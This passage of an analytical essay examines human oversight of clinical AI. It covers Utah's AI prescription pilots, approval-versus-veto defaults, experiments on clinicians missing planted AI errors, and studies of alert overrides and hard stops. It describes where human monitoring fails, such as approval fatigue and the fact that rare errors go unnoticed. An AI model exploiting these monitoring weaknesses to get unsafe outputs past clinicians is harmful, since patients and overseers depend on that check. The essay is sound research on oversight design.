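On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this goes from level 5 to level 7. In the second phase, prescriptions don't wait for a possible objection, so the physician can only look for errors to reverse afterward. That review can still come in time to prevent harm, because most of these drugs are ones the patient already takes, and many do harm slowly if at all. But the list also includes blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the next tablet may harm a patient who has begun to bleed. The agreement sets no deadline for the retrospective review, and the Utah Department of Commerce says only that it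 must come "soon after".

The physicians' 91 per cent agreement rate slightly understates how well the software performed. In the other 9 per cent of recommended renewals, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the software. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, notes that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

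The default matters most in the remaining 3 per cent of cases. The software recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, so out of 1,000 requests it would renew about 22 that neither physician would have approved on the information gathered. In the first two phases, a doctor sees all of these, before or after the prescription goes out. In the third, a 5 to 10 per cent sample would contain one or two of the 22. Sampling at that rate can show whether the system is getting worse, but it cannot protect patients whose renewals are not in the sample.

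The software can also be too cautious. It sent 28 per cent of requests to doctors, who judged 31 per cent of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would spare some patients a wait, but the first phase measured the system's safety before any such change.

The agreement lists what the company must measure before each new phase, including how often physicians concur, but gives no pass mark, whereas Utah's newer acne pilot sets one. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The company, Nolla Health, may then issue prescriptions directly to up to 500 patients, with a physician reviewing every case at least weekly. Review then drops to a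 monthly sample of 10 per cent of cases. Each step requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Whether Doctronic would meet the 95 per cent threshold depends on how agreement is defined, because its rate is 91 per cent by one definition and 97 per cent by another.

Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase. It also reported that the company would check 10 per cent of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement and the state's letter both require a review of every case. Under the reported plan, about 900 fewer patients would have their cases reviewed. In October 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included Doctronic among the state's AI pilots. The original agreement ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to another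 12. The pilot would need that extension to continue past late October.

### Choosing a default

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued for approval when it asked the state to suspend the pilot. It wrote that each refill requires a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. But patients do run out of tablets while they wait for a signature. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30 per cent of the problem. It is not known whether the software reduces this harm, and about three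 months into the pilot the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit.

Approval also becomes harder to give properly as requests multiply. If the noradrenaline system proposes a new rate every five minutes, a nurse with two such patients has 288 proposals to answer in a twelve-hour shift. At 15 seconds each, that takes 72 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents: after many routine requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. A hospital can then still have the delays of waiting for approval, even though few proposals are properly checked. Requiring approval for every decision would also limit the savings that attract companies. Oskowitz told the Associated Press, in a story that ABC News republished, that he envisions doctors managing thousands more patients than they can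 today, which they could not do if they had to sign for each decision.

Acting unless stopped avoids this burden and keeps treatment moving, but it treats silence as agreement. The record is the same whether a nurse studied and accepted the proposal or was in another room, unless the system logs whether anyone opened the screen.

The choice between the two designs depends on how often proposals are wrong and how much more harm a wrong change does than a delayed right one. As a rough example, suppose that one proposed rate change in 100 is wrong, that staff recognise every wrong one they get to, and that they can approve early under either design. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 are wrong and 990 are right. Staff fail to answer 22 per cent of either kind within a minute. If the system acts after 60 seconds unless stopped, about 2 wrong changes go through. If it waits for approval, about 220 right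 changes are delayed by more than a minute. The ratio is 99 to 1 however quickly staff answer, because late answers cause both problems. Approval is therefore the better default if a wrong change does more than 99 times the harm of a delayed right one. If one proposal in ten is wrong, that threshold falls to 9 times.

This calculation treats a ninety-second delay the same as an hour's delay and ignores fatigue, so nobody should use it to configure a pump. But it explains why a defibrillator can reasonably act unless stopped while g-AMIE waits for approval. In fibrillation, a delayed shock is about the worst possible outcome. A non-urgent diagnosis can usually wait a few hours, but a wrong one may send a patient home with a treatable cancer. The calculation also suggests that a new system should begin by waiting for approval, as both Utah pilots did, because nobody yet knows its error rate.

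Regulators face the same choice. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license companies to provide clinical care through AI, including care with no human supervision of individual cases. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. Utah, in its slides, asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. Under a 90-day rule, companies in a backlog of that size could receive licences before any official had examined their applications.

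A hospital can set different defaults for different changes. The noradrenaline system could make small changes by itself and wait for approval of large ones, say those that would take the rate more than 1 millilitre an hour from the last rate a person approved. The jump from 6 to 8 after someone lowered the bed would then wait for a nurse's approval. The limit has to be measured from the last approved rate because, if it were measured from the current rate, the system could go from 6 to 8 in small steps without approval.

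## Whether clinicians reject the right outputs

Clinicians with plenty of time to consider outputs can still accept unsafe ones (wrong acceptance) or reject safe ones (wrong rejection). Counting only wrong acceptances would be misleading, because a doctor who rejected every output would get a perfect score and the AI system would be useless.

### How to test a clinician's judgement

Hospital records show how often clinicians override a system, but seldom whether they were right to. Researchers therefore write patient cases, pair some with safe outputs and others with deliberately unsafe ones, and show every clinician a mixture. In the most informative version, the clinician commits to a decision before seeing the output and decides again afterwards, so that researchers can compare the two decisions and see what the output changed.

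*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the noradrenaline case. At Imperial College London, 38 intensive care doctors took turns in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI system. A researcher played the bedside nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the coming hour, then saw the AI system's doses and could revise the prescription.

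The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The researchers told the doctors that the system had performed well on past records but was untested on new patients. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that the doctors would begin with some trust in the system.

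At the end of each case, the doctor answered a separate question about whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically. This question identifies vetoes rather than mere disagreement. A doctor might prefer a slightly lower dose without thinking the system's dose dangerous, and a question about agreement would count that preference as a rejection.

The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which the doctor did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The paper includes these cases because a senior would most likely have refused the recommendation. The 29 per cent counts only stops, so it is not directly comparable with the 92 per cent.

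The doctors stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, referred another 7 to a senior colleague and let 6 through. The 7 referrals are weak evidence that the doctors recognised the recommendations as unsafe, because doctors had wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any recommendation. Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for a second opinion much more often than their seniors (70 against 28 per cent).

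The eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. But they did not look more at the system's explanations, and they did not go back to the monitor, the chart or the patient to find out why the dose was odd. They hardly needed to when the dose was extreme, but in the lowered-bed case only a look at the bedside would reveal the error.

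In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed a dose they had just stopped. The other 36 did not change their decisions.

An output can also influence a doctor who rejects it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as how far the doctor moved from their first dose towards the system's dose, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A doctor who first chose 6, saw 12 and settled on 7.5 would score 0.25. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a doctor who overrides an unsafe dose may still end up closer to it than their first choice was.

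Some of the refusals of "safe" doses were probably differences of clinical opinion rather than mistakes, and the patient would have received another reasonable dose. There is no established correct dose in sepsis, and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely for the same patient. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports 93 per cent agreement with the safe and unsafe labels among the doctors who piloted the cases.

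### What happens when errors are rare

In the simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe. A system with that error rate would never be used on a ward, so suppose that 10 of every 1,000 outputs are unsafe. At the headline rates, doctors would catch about 9 of those 10 and refuse 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3 per cent of their refusals would be warranted, compared with 59 per cent in the simulation. If doctors caught 83 per cent of unsafe outputs instead of 92, the share would still be about 3 per cent, because safe outputs far outnumber unsafe ones.

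At that rate, a nurse with 288 proposals to answer in a shift would refuse more than 80 safe ones. Most people would soon start accepting more proposals, and the number of errors they then missed would depend on how well they could tell safe proposals from unsafe ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics first applied to radar, separates that ability from a person's readiness to refuse. Suppose every output gives the doctor some impression of danger. Unsafe outputs tend to give a stronger impression, but the two bell curves overlap, and the doctor refuses anything above a personal threshold. Sensitivity, or d-prime (d′), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

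d′ = z(share of unsafe outputs refused) − z(share of safe outputs refused).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A doctor who cannot tell safe from unsafe has a d′ of 0. The headline rates from Imperial give

z(0.92) − z(0.29) ≈ 1.41 + 0.55 = 1.96.

Counting only stops, for both safe and unsafe recommendations, gives 0.95 + 0.55, or about 1.51. Counting requests for a senior colleague for both gives between 1.0 and 1.8, depending on how many of the safe recommendations that prompted such requests (36 per cent) the doctors also stopped. The fairest single figure is therefore 1.5, well below the 1.96 that the abstract implies.

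The table keeps d′ at 1.51 and moves only the threshold, assuming that the two curves have the same width.

| Safe outputs refused | Unsafe outputs caught | Refusals per 1,000 outputs, 10 of them unsafe | Share of refusals warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 83% | 295 | 3% |
| 10% | 59% | 105 | 6% |
| 5% | 45% | 54 | 8% |
| 1% | 21% | 12 | 17% |

A doctor who refuses only one in twenty safe outputs accepts more than half of the unsafe ones, and most hospitals would find even that rate of needless refusals tiresome. The doctors in the first and last rows are equally skilled, but the one in the last row is much less willing to refuse an output.

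People seem to move their thresholds this way when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, knowing that cancer was common among them, they missed 12 per cent.

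These were cancers, not AI errors, but the same thing probably happens when people check a machine that is nearly always right. If so, experiments with frequent planted errors overstate how vigilant clinicians are on a ward. A better AI system would also be harder to supervise, because its errors would be too rare to keep people looking for them.

### Experiments in which most errors got through

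Doctors have done far worse than at Imperial even when errors were frequent. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and asked them to edit the replies before sending. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the doctors on average left two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem in each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

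The study reports no wrong rejections. These matter less for messages, because rewording a sound draft takes the doctor a minute and rarely harms the patient.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when they were shown incorrect ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of automation bias. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly, moderately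 experienced ones 25 per cent and very experienced ones 46 per cent.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes a model had made, whereas both studies above used errors written for the purpose. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. They could then change their answers after seeing those of CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites them. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

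CORA helped on average, but a veto matters only when the system is wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the doctors had the right answer 48 times (52 per cent) before they saw CORA's answer and 31 times (34 per cent) afterwards.

The most widely discussed trial of this kind is harder to interpret. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of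 the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the flawed group lost three good recommendations as well as receiving three bad ones. They would have scored lower even if they had ignored every error. The trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal, but not how much of the loss came from doctors accepting bad advice.

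A group without AI can show whether bad advice leaves clinicians worse off than no advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) included such a baseline in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised survey of 457 clinicians. Participants diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure correctly 73 per cent of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

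### Why the results differ

In the table, a doctor "caught" a wrong output by stopping the dose, correcting the message or giving the right answer despite the suggestion.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs | Doctor judged first | Wrong outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 2 in 6 | Yes | 83% |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 in 18 | No | 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 in 40 | No | 20–46% |
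| Chanda and colleagues | 92 in 736 | Yes | 34% |

The size of the error probably explains most of the gap. The Imperial team chose doses that most intensive care doctors would find inappropriate, and acknowledged that this could inflate the proportion stopped. CORA's wrong answers were options on exam questions, often with a reference attached. Omissions, such as a warning left out of a message, are especially hard to catch because the message still reads smoothly and the reader has to think of what is missing.

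After every case, the Imperial doctors also answered a direct question about stopping. Biro's doctors had to think about whether a draft was dangerous without being prompted, while answering their messages. Most clinical software is more like the messaging task than the simulation, since it offers a "sign" button and does not ask whether the output is safe.

Expertise helps, but only partly. The very experienced radiologists still followed most of the wrong suggestions, although they caught more than twice as many as the inexperienced ones. The Imperial doctors all worked in intensive care and were dosing drugs they use every day, so they would have noticed a tenfold error at once. A general doctor covering the unit at night might not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong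 outputs more often, and that people defer more as an output becomes harder to check.

None of these experiments varied workload, so they provide little evidence about its effect. The Imperial doctors had no time limit, and the researchers allowed about seven minutes a patient. Qazi's doctors had more than twelve minutes a case, and flawed advice still made their performance much worse, so time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. A busy ward would presumably make all of these figures worse, but the size of the effect is unknown.

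Whether doctors committed to an answer before seeing the AI output doesn't distinguish the good results from the bad ones either. They did so in both the best experiment in the table and one of the worst.

### Judging before seeing the output

Making people decide before they see the AI's output is nevertheless the remedy with the clearest rationale. A doctor who has already written down a rate of 6 notices that the system's rate is 8, while a doctor who sees the 8 first may never work out a rate. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites research in which they reduced over-reliance. In an early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), they reduced it among people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, but the participants gave the lowest ratings to the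 designs that worked best. A hospital that adds such a step should expect complaints and workarounds.

The best clinical trial of whether doctors should judge before or after seeing the AI's analysis found no overall benefit to either order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first and others gave their own first. For both groups, the system then produced a comparison of the two analyses. Doctors who judged first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI first scored 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points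 higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This result doesn't refute the case for judging first, because the researchers planted no errors in GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 alone scored 87 per cent, higher than either group of doctors, so agreeing with it was the best strategy in most cases. The trial measured how doctors can get the most from advice that is usually right, not how well they reject wrong advice, which a veto requires. Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomises whether doctors judge before or after seeing the AI's output and plants errors in both groups.

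Everett and colleagues found a flaw in the usual way of having doctors judge first. Those doctors pasted their diagnoses into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor went first and 3 per cent when the AI did. This agreement reassures the doctor without adding evidence. The software should therefore produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and hide that answer until the doctor has committed to a diagnosis.

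Asking a nurse to write down an infusion rate before each of 288 proposals would be impractical, but it could work for the few large changes that need approval anyway. It still would not reveal the misplaced sensor, because the nurse would start from the same false reading.

### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether a system that gives its reasons is easier to correct, as many designers hope. The results differ partly because the studies measure different things.

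The most favourable result comes from a study in which doctors read radiology cases with several forms of help from GPT-4. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over no help, compared with 5 points for a standard answer and 2.5 for a list of possible diagnoses. The underlying paper, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), argues that reasons in plain language can help a doctor verify a suggestion. Higher overall accuracy doesn't establish this, because an explanation can raise the average merely by persuading doctors to accept good advice more often.

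Experiments that look at bad advice separately are less encouraging. In the study by Jabbour's team, the biased model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the unaided level. With image explanations added, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

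Citations can make matters worse in the same way. Before giving a final answer, the doctors in the CORA study judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, as careful doctors are supposed to do. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent) if they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent) if they did. The comparison isn't randomised, and the errors that seemed well supported may have been the more plausible ones, but the difference is hard to dismiss, even with so few cases.

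According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which could reconcile these findings. "Rate increased because pressure is 61" gives a nurse nothing to check, because it repeats the false reading. A recent arm-cuff measurement displayed next to the 61 would take two seconds to compare and does not depend on the height of the sensor. Designers would do better to use screen space for independent evidence than for the algorithm's reasoning.

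### Warnings and reliability signals

Warning people that the system makes mistakes does little to reduce their errors while they are using it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants classified samples of cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of sample. On that type, the error rate was 32 per cent for people who had been warned, 35 per cent for people who had not, and 4 per cent for people working without AI. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rate was 15 per cent with a warning and 24 per cent without. Qazi's doctors had received 20 hours of what amounted to a warning.

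A warning about a particular output is more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 doctors trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic-light colour based on the average rating from three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

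The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand. Other models can easily give a low score to a mistake that no good model would have made, but real errors are often shared by several models, because they learned from similar text or received the same misleading data, such as the false pressure of 61.

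### Planted errors in routine work

A hospital could also use planted errors on the ward to measure vigilance and maintain it. Airport security already does this. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether they caught it.

Laboratory evidence suggests that practice with feedback can counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to reduce these misses, and most failed. They succeeded with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and volunteers received feedback on every answer. The volunteers then kept a better threshold for reporting a target through later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

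The practice changed the volunteers' thresholds, not their ability to tell targets from other objects, so catching more targets also meant more false alarms. In the d′ table, moving from the 5 per cent row to the 10 per cent row means catching 1.4 more unsafe outputs per 1,000 and refusing about 50 more safe ones, or roughly 34 unnecessary refusals for each extra catch. That is worthwhile if an unsafe output could kill the patient and a refusal delays a small adjustment by a minute, but it would waste the staff's time if the system's errors are mostly trivial.

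A hospital needs about 60 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of around 80 per cent to within ten points either way. If it plants one error in every hundred proposals, a nurse who reviews 288 proposals a shift will see about three, so estimating that nurse's catch rate takes around 20 shifts. Pooling results across the unit is quicker but doesn't show which nurses approve everything.

Safety is the greater difficulty. If a nurse approves a planted rate of 80 millilitres an hour, the system must discard it before it reaches the pump and tell the nurse that it was a test. A system that acts unless stopped must do the same when nobody responds. If this safeguard failed, the patient would receive an overdose. Tests also take attention from real patients, and staff who learn that some dangerous proposals are fake may treat a real one as a test.

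Planted outputs also test only whether staff notice a strange dose. To test whether they would notice a misplaced sensor, the hospital would have to falsify the blood pressure reading of a patient on noradrenaline, which no ethics committee should allow outside a simulator.

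## Overriding alerts and hard stops

Hospitals have decades of experience with doctors overriding the ordering system's alerts to go ahead with a prescription. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that interact, rather than from a learned model.

Extra effort has opposite effects on overriding an alert and refusing an AI system's dose, because overriding removes a safeguard and refusing applies one. Making a doctor phone the pharmacy before overriding a bleeding warning delays a risky order. But if a nurse must phone someone before refusing a pump rate of 8 millilitres an hour, a system that acts unless stopped will speed up the pump during the call. Staff should be able to refuse an AI system's dose with one press and explain afterwards, and any extra step should be required only for accepting the dose.

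Clinicians who habitually choose the quickest way to finish a task would override many alerts but reject very few of an AI system's proposals, because overriding an alert and accepting a proposal both let the treatment go ahead. A 90 per cent override rate for alerts therefore does not suggest that clinicians will refuse 90 per cent of an AI system's proposals. The alert studies are still useful for learning how people respond to frequent prompts and what happens to patients when software makes a treatment hard to order.

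### Degrees of friction

Ordering systems differ in how much they demand of a prescriber who wants to go ahead.

| Design | What the prescriber must do to proceed |
|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing, because the message simply appears beside the order |
| Dismissible alert (soft stop) | Close or acknowledge a pop-up |
| Alert requiring a reason | Pick a reason from a list or type one |
| Hard stop | Change the order or take a substantial extra step, such as phoning a pharmacist |
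| Second person's approval | Wait until another qualified person agrees |

Authors define "hard stop" differently. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the term only for a block that clinicians cannot override, or can override only after significant action such as consulting a specialist. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, applies it to any alert that requires a response. A hospital that reports good results from "hard stops" may therefore have added only a box that clinicians must tick.

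The North Carolina study also lists default quantities, a method that involves no warning. The order form opens with a quantity already filled in, typically enough opioid for three, five or seven days. An AI system that fills in a dose for the prescriber to sign influences the prescriber in the same way.

A learned model can also supply the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool in the Penda Health clinics in Kenya. A language model checks the record each time the clinician leaves a field such as diagnosis or medication, and returns a green, yellow or red result. A red result means a safety-critical issue and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Even a red result is a soft stop, so the clinician can still ignore the model when it is wrong.

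### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review of 17 papers, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46 to 96 per cent, across 23 studies.

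In many of those studies, pharmacists or doctors also reviewed the patients' charts and judged each override against criteria drawn from guidelines. They judged 29 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Most overrides of allergy alerts were judged appropriate (63 to 100 per cent), often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interaction alerts the range was 0 to 95 per cent, though the zero comes from a study with only 15 such overrides.

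The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether doctors are right to override alerts, as figures from one Boston teaching hospital show. Between 2009 and 2011, its intensive care doctors overrode 74 per cent of kidney-related alerts, and reviewers judged 27 per cent of those overrides appropriate. By 2016 the hospital had replaced its own carefully tuned alerts with a commercial set. Doctors then overrode 97 per cent, and reviewers judged 87.5 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Many of the new alerts were about routine potassium and magnesium replacement, and doctors were usually right to ignore them. On these figures, about 54 of every 100 old alerts ended in an inappropriate override, compared with 12 of every 100 new ones. But the new system produced about five times as many alerts, so the total number of inappropriate overrides may not have fallen.

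Inappropriate overrides seem to put patients at greater risk. In the later Boston study, which covered several types of alert, harm from the drug was about six times as common after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (16.5 against 2.7 events per 100). This association does not show that the overrides caused the harm, and reviewers were certain that the drug was responsible in only 4 of the 56 events.

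The data closest to the noradrenaline case come from infusion pumps. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. A smart pump contains a library of drugs with dose limits. If a nurse enters a rate beyond a soft limit, the nurse must confirm it. If the rate is beyond a hard limit, the nurse must enter a different rate or stop using the library. Another alert appears when a new rate differs from the current one by more than a set percentage, so a rise from 6 to 8 might trigger it.

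Users overrode 96.4 per cent of the alerts they could override, and changed the settings after about one in 28. Many of the large rate changes were probably deliberate, since nurses adjust doses of drugs like noradrenaline throughout the day, but the data include neither the drugs nor the reasons.

Hard limits produced about one in 13 alerts but 68 per cent of "good catches", the study's term for alerts that led to reprogramming. This comparison overstates the benefit of hard limits, because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a good catch. Such an alert shows that the block works, but not that the rate was dangerous. A nurse can also bypass all the limits by running the pump in basic mode, outside the library, as happened in about 4 per cent of infusions.

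### What happens when software blocks an order

Requiring prescribers to respond to an alert may not make them more likely to heed it. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested warnings about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some prescribers saw a passive commercial alert, and others saw a customised one that they had to answer. Prescribers dropped the order after 25 per cent of the customised alerts and 28 per cent of the passive ones.

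The same team also tested a much stronger intervention, which Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The trial included nearly 2,000 prescribers, almost all of them doctors in training, at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together greatly increase the risk of bleeding. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed both. In the other group, the computer blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Prescribers could get past this "nearly hard stop" by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the pneumonia exemption only seven times.

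The researchers counted an alert as successful if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Prescribers reordered within that time after 43 per cent of 194 alerts, compared with 86.5 per cent of the 148 occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared, so the block halved reordering. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

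The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it early because four patients in the hard-stop group received necessary treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive a preventive antibiotic. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. None of the four patients' records showed an infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts had involved only 52 patients, so the hard stop had disrupted necessary treatment for about one in 13. Before the trial, the board had been so confident the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

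Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not review how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The trial does show that an official way around a block is not enough unless patients who need the blocked treatment get it in time.

A hard stop is safer when delay is unlikely to do much harm. *Role of diagnostic stewardship in reducing healthcare-facility–onset Clostridioides difficile infections* reports on a hospital's block on unnecessary tests for a bowel infection. The test cannot distinguish people who are ill from people who merely carry the bacterium, so unnecessary testing leads to treatment that patients don't need. The block reduced testing, and the hospital recorded no harm from delayed tests. A hard limit on noradrenaline makes sense at a rate that no patient should receive, say 80 millilitres an hour, and would stop an AI system's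 command as well as a nurse's typing error. A block on every increase, however, could kill a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing.

Staff who find a block unreasonable look for ways around it. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), guidance from the medication-safety institute ISMP, recommends that hospitals involve doctors and pharmacists in deciding which hard stops to introduce.

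The wider evidence on alerts is favourable but weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84 per cent) found better prescribing. The share was 89 per cent among non-randomised studies but only 62 per cent among randomised trials. Only 11 studies reported whether patients fared any better, and seven of those found a benefit.

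### Why an override rate proves little

A 90 per cent override rate may mean that the alerts are useless or that doctors are careless. Doctors may reject only 1 per cent of an AI system's proposals because the system is excellent or because they approve proposals without checking them. Recent studies suggest several other explanations.

Sometimes the alert itself malfunctions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medicines. It appeared when a doctor opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part, so dismissing the alert was the only sensible response.

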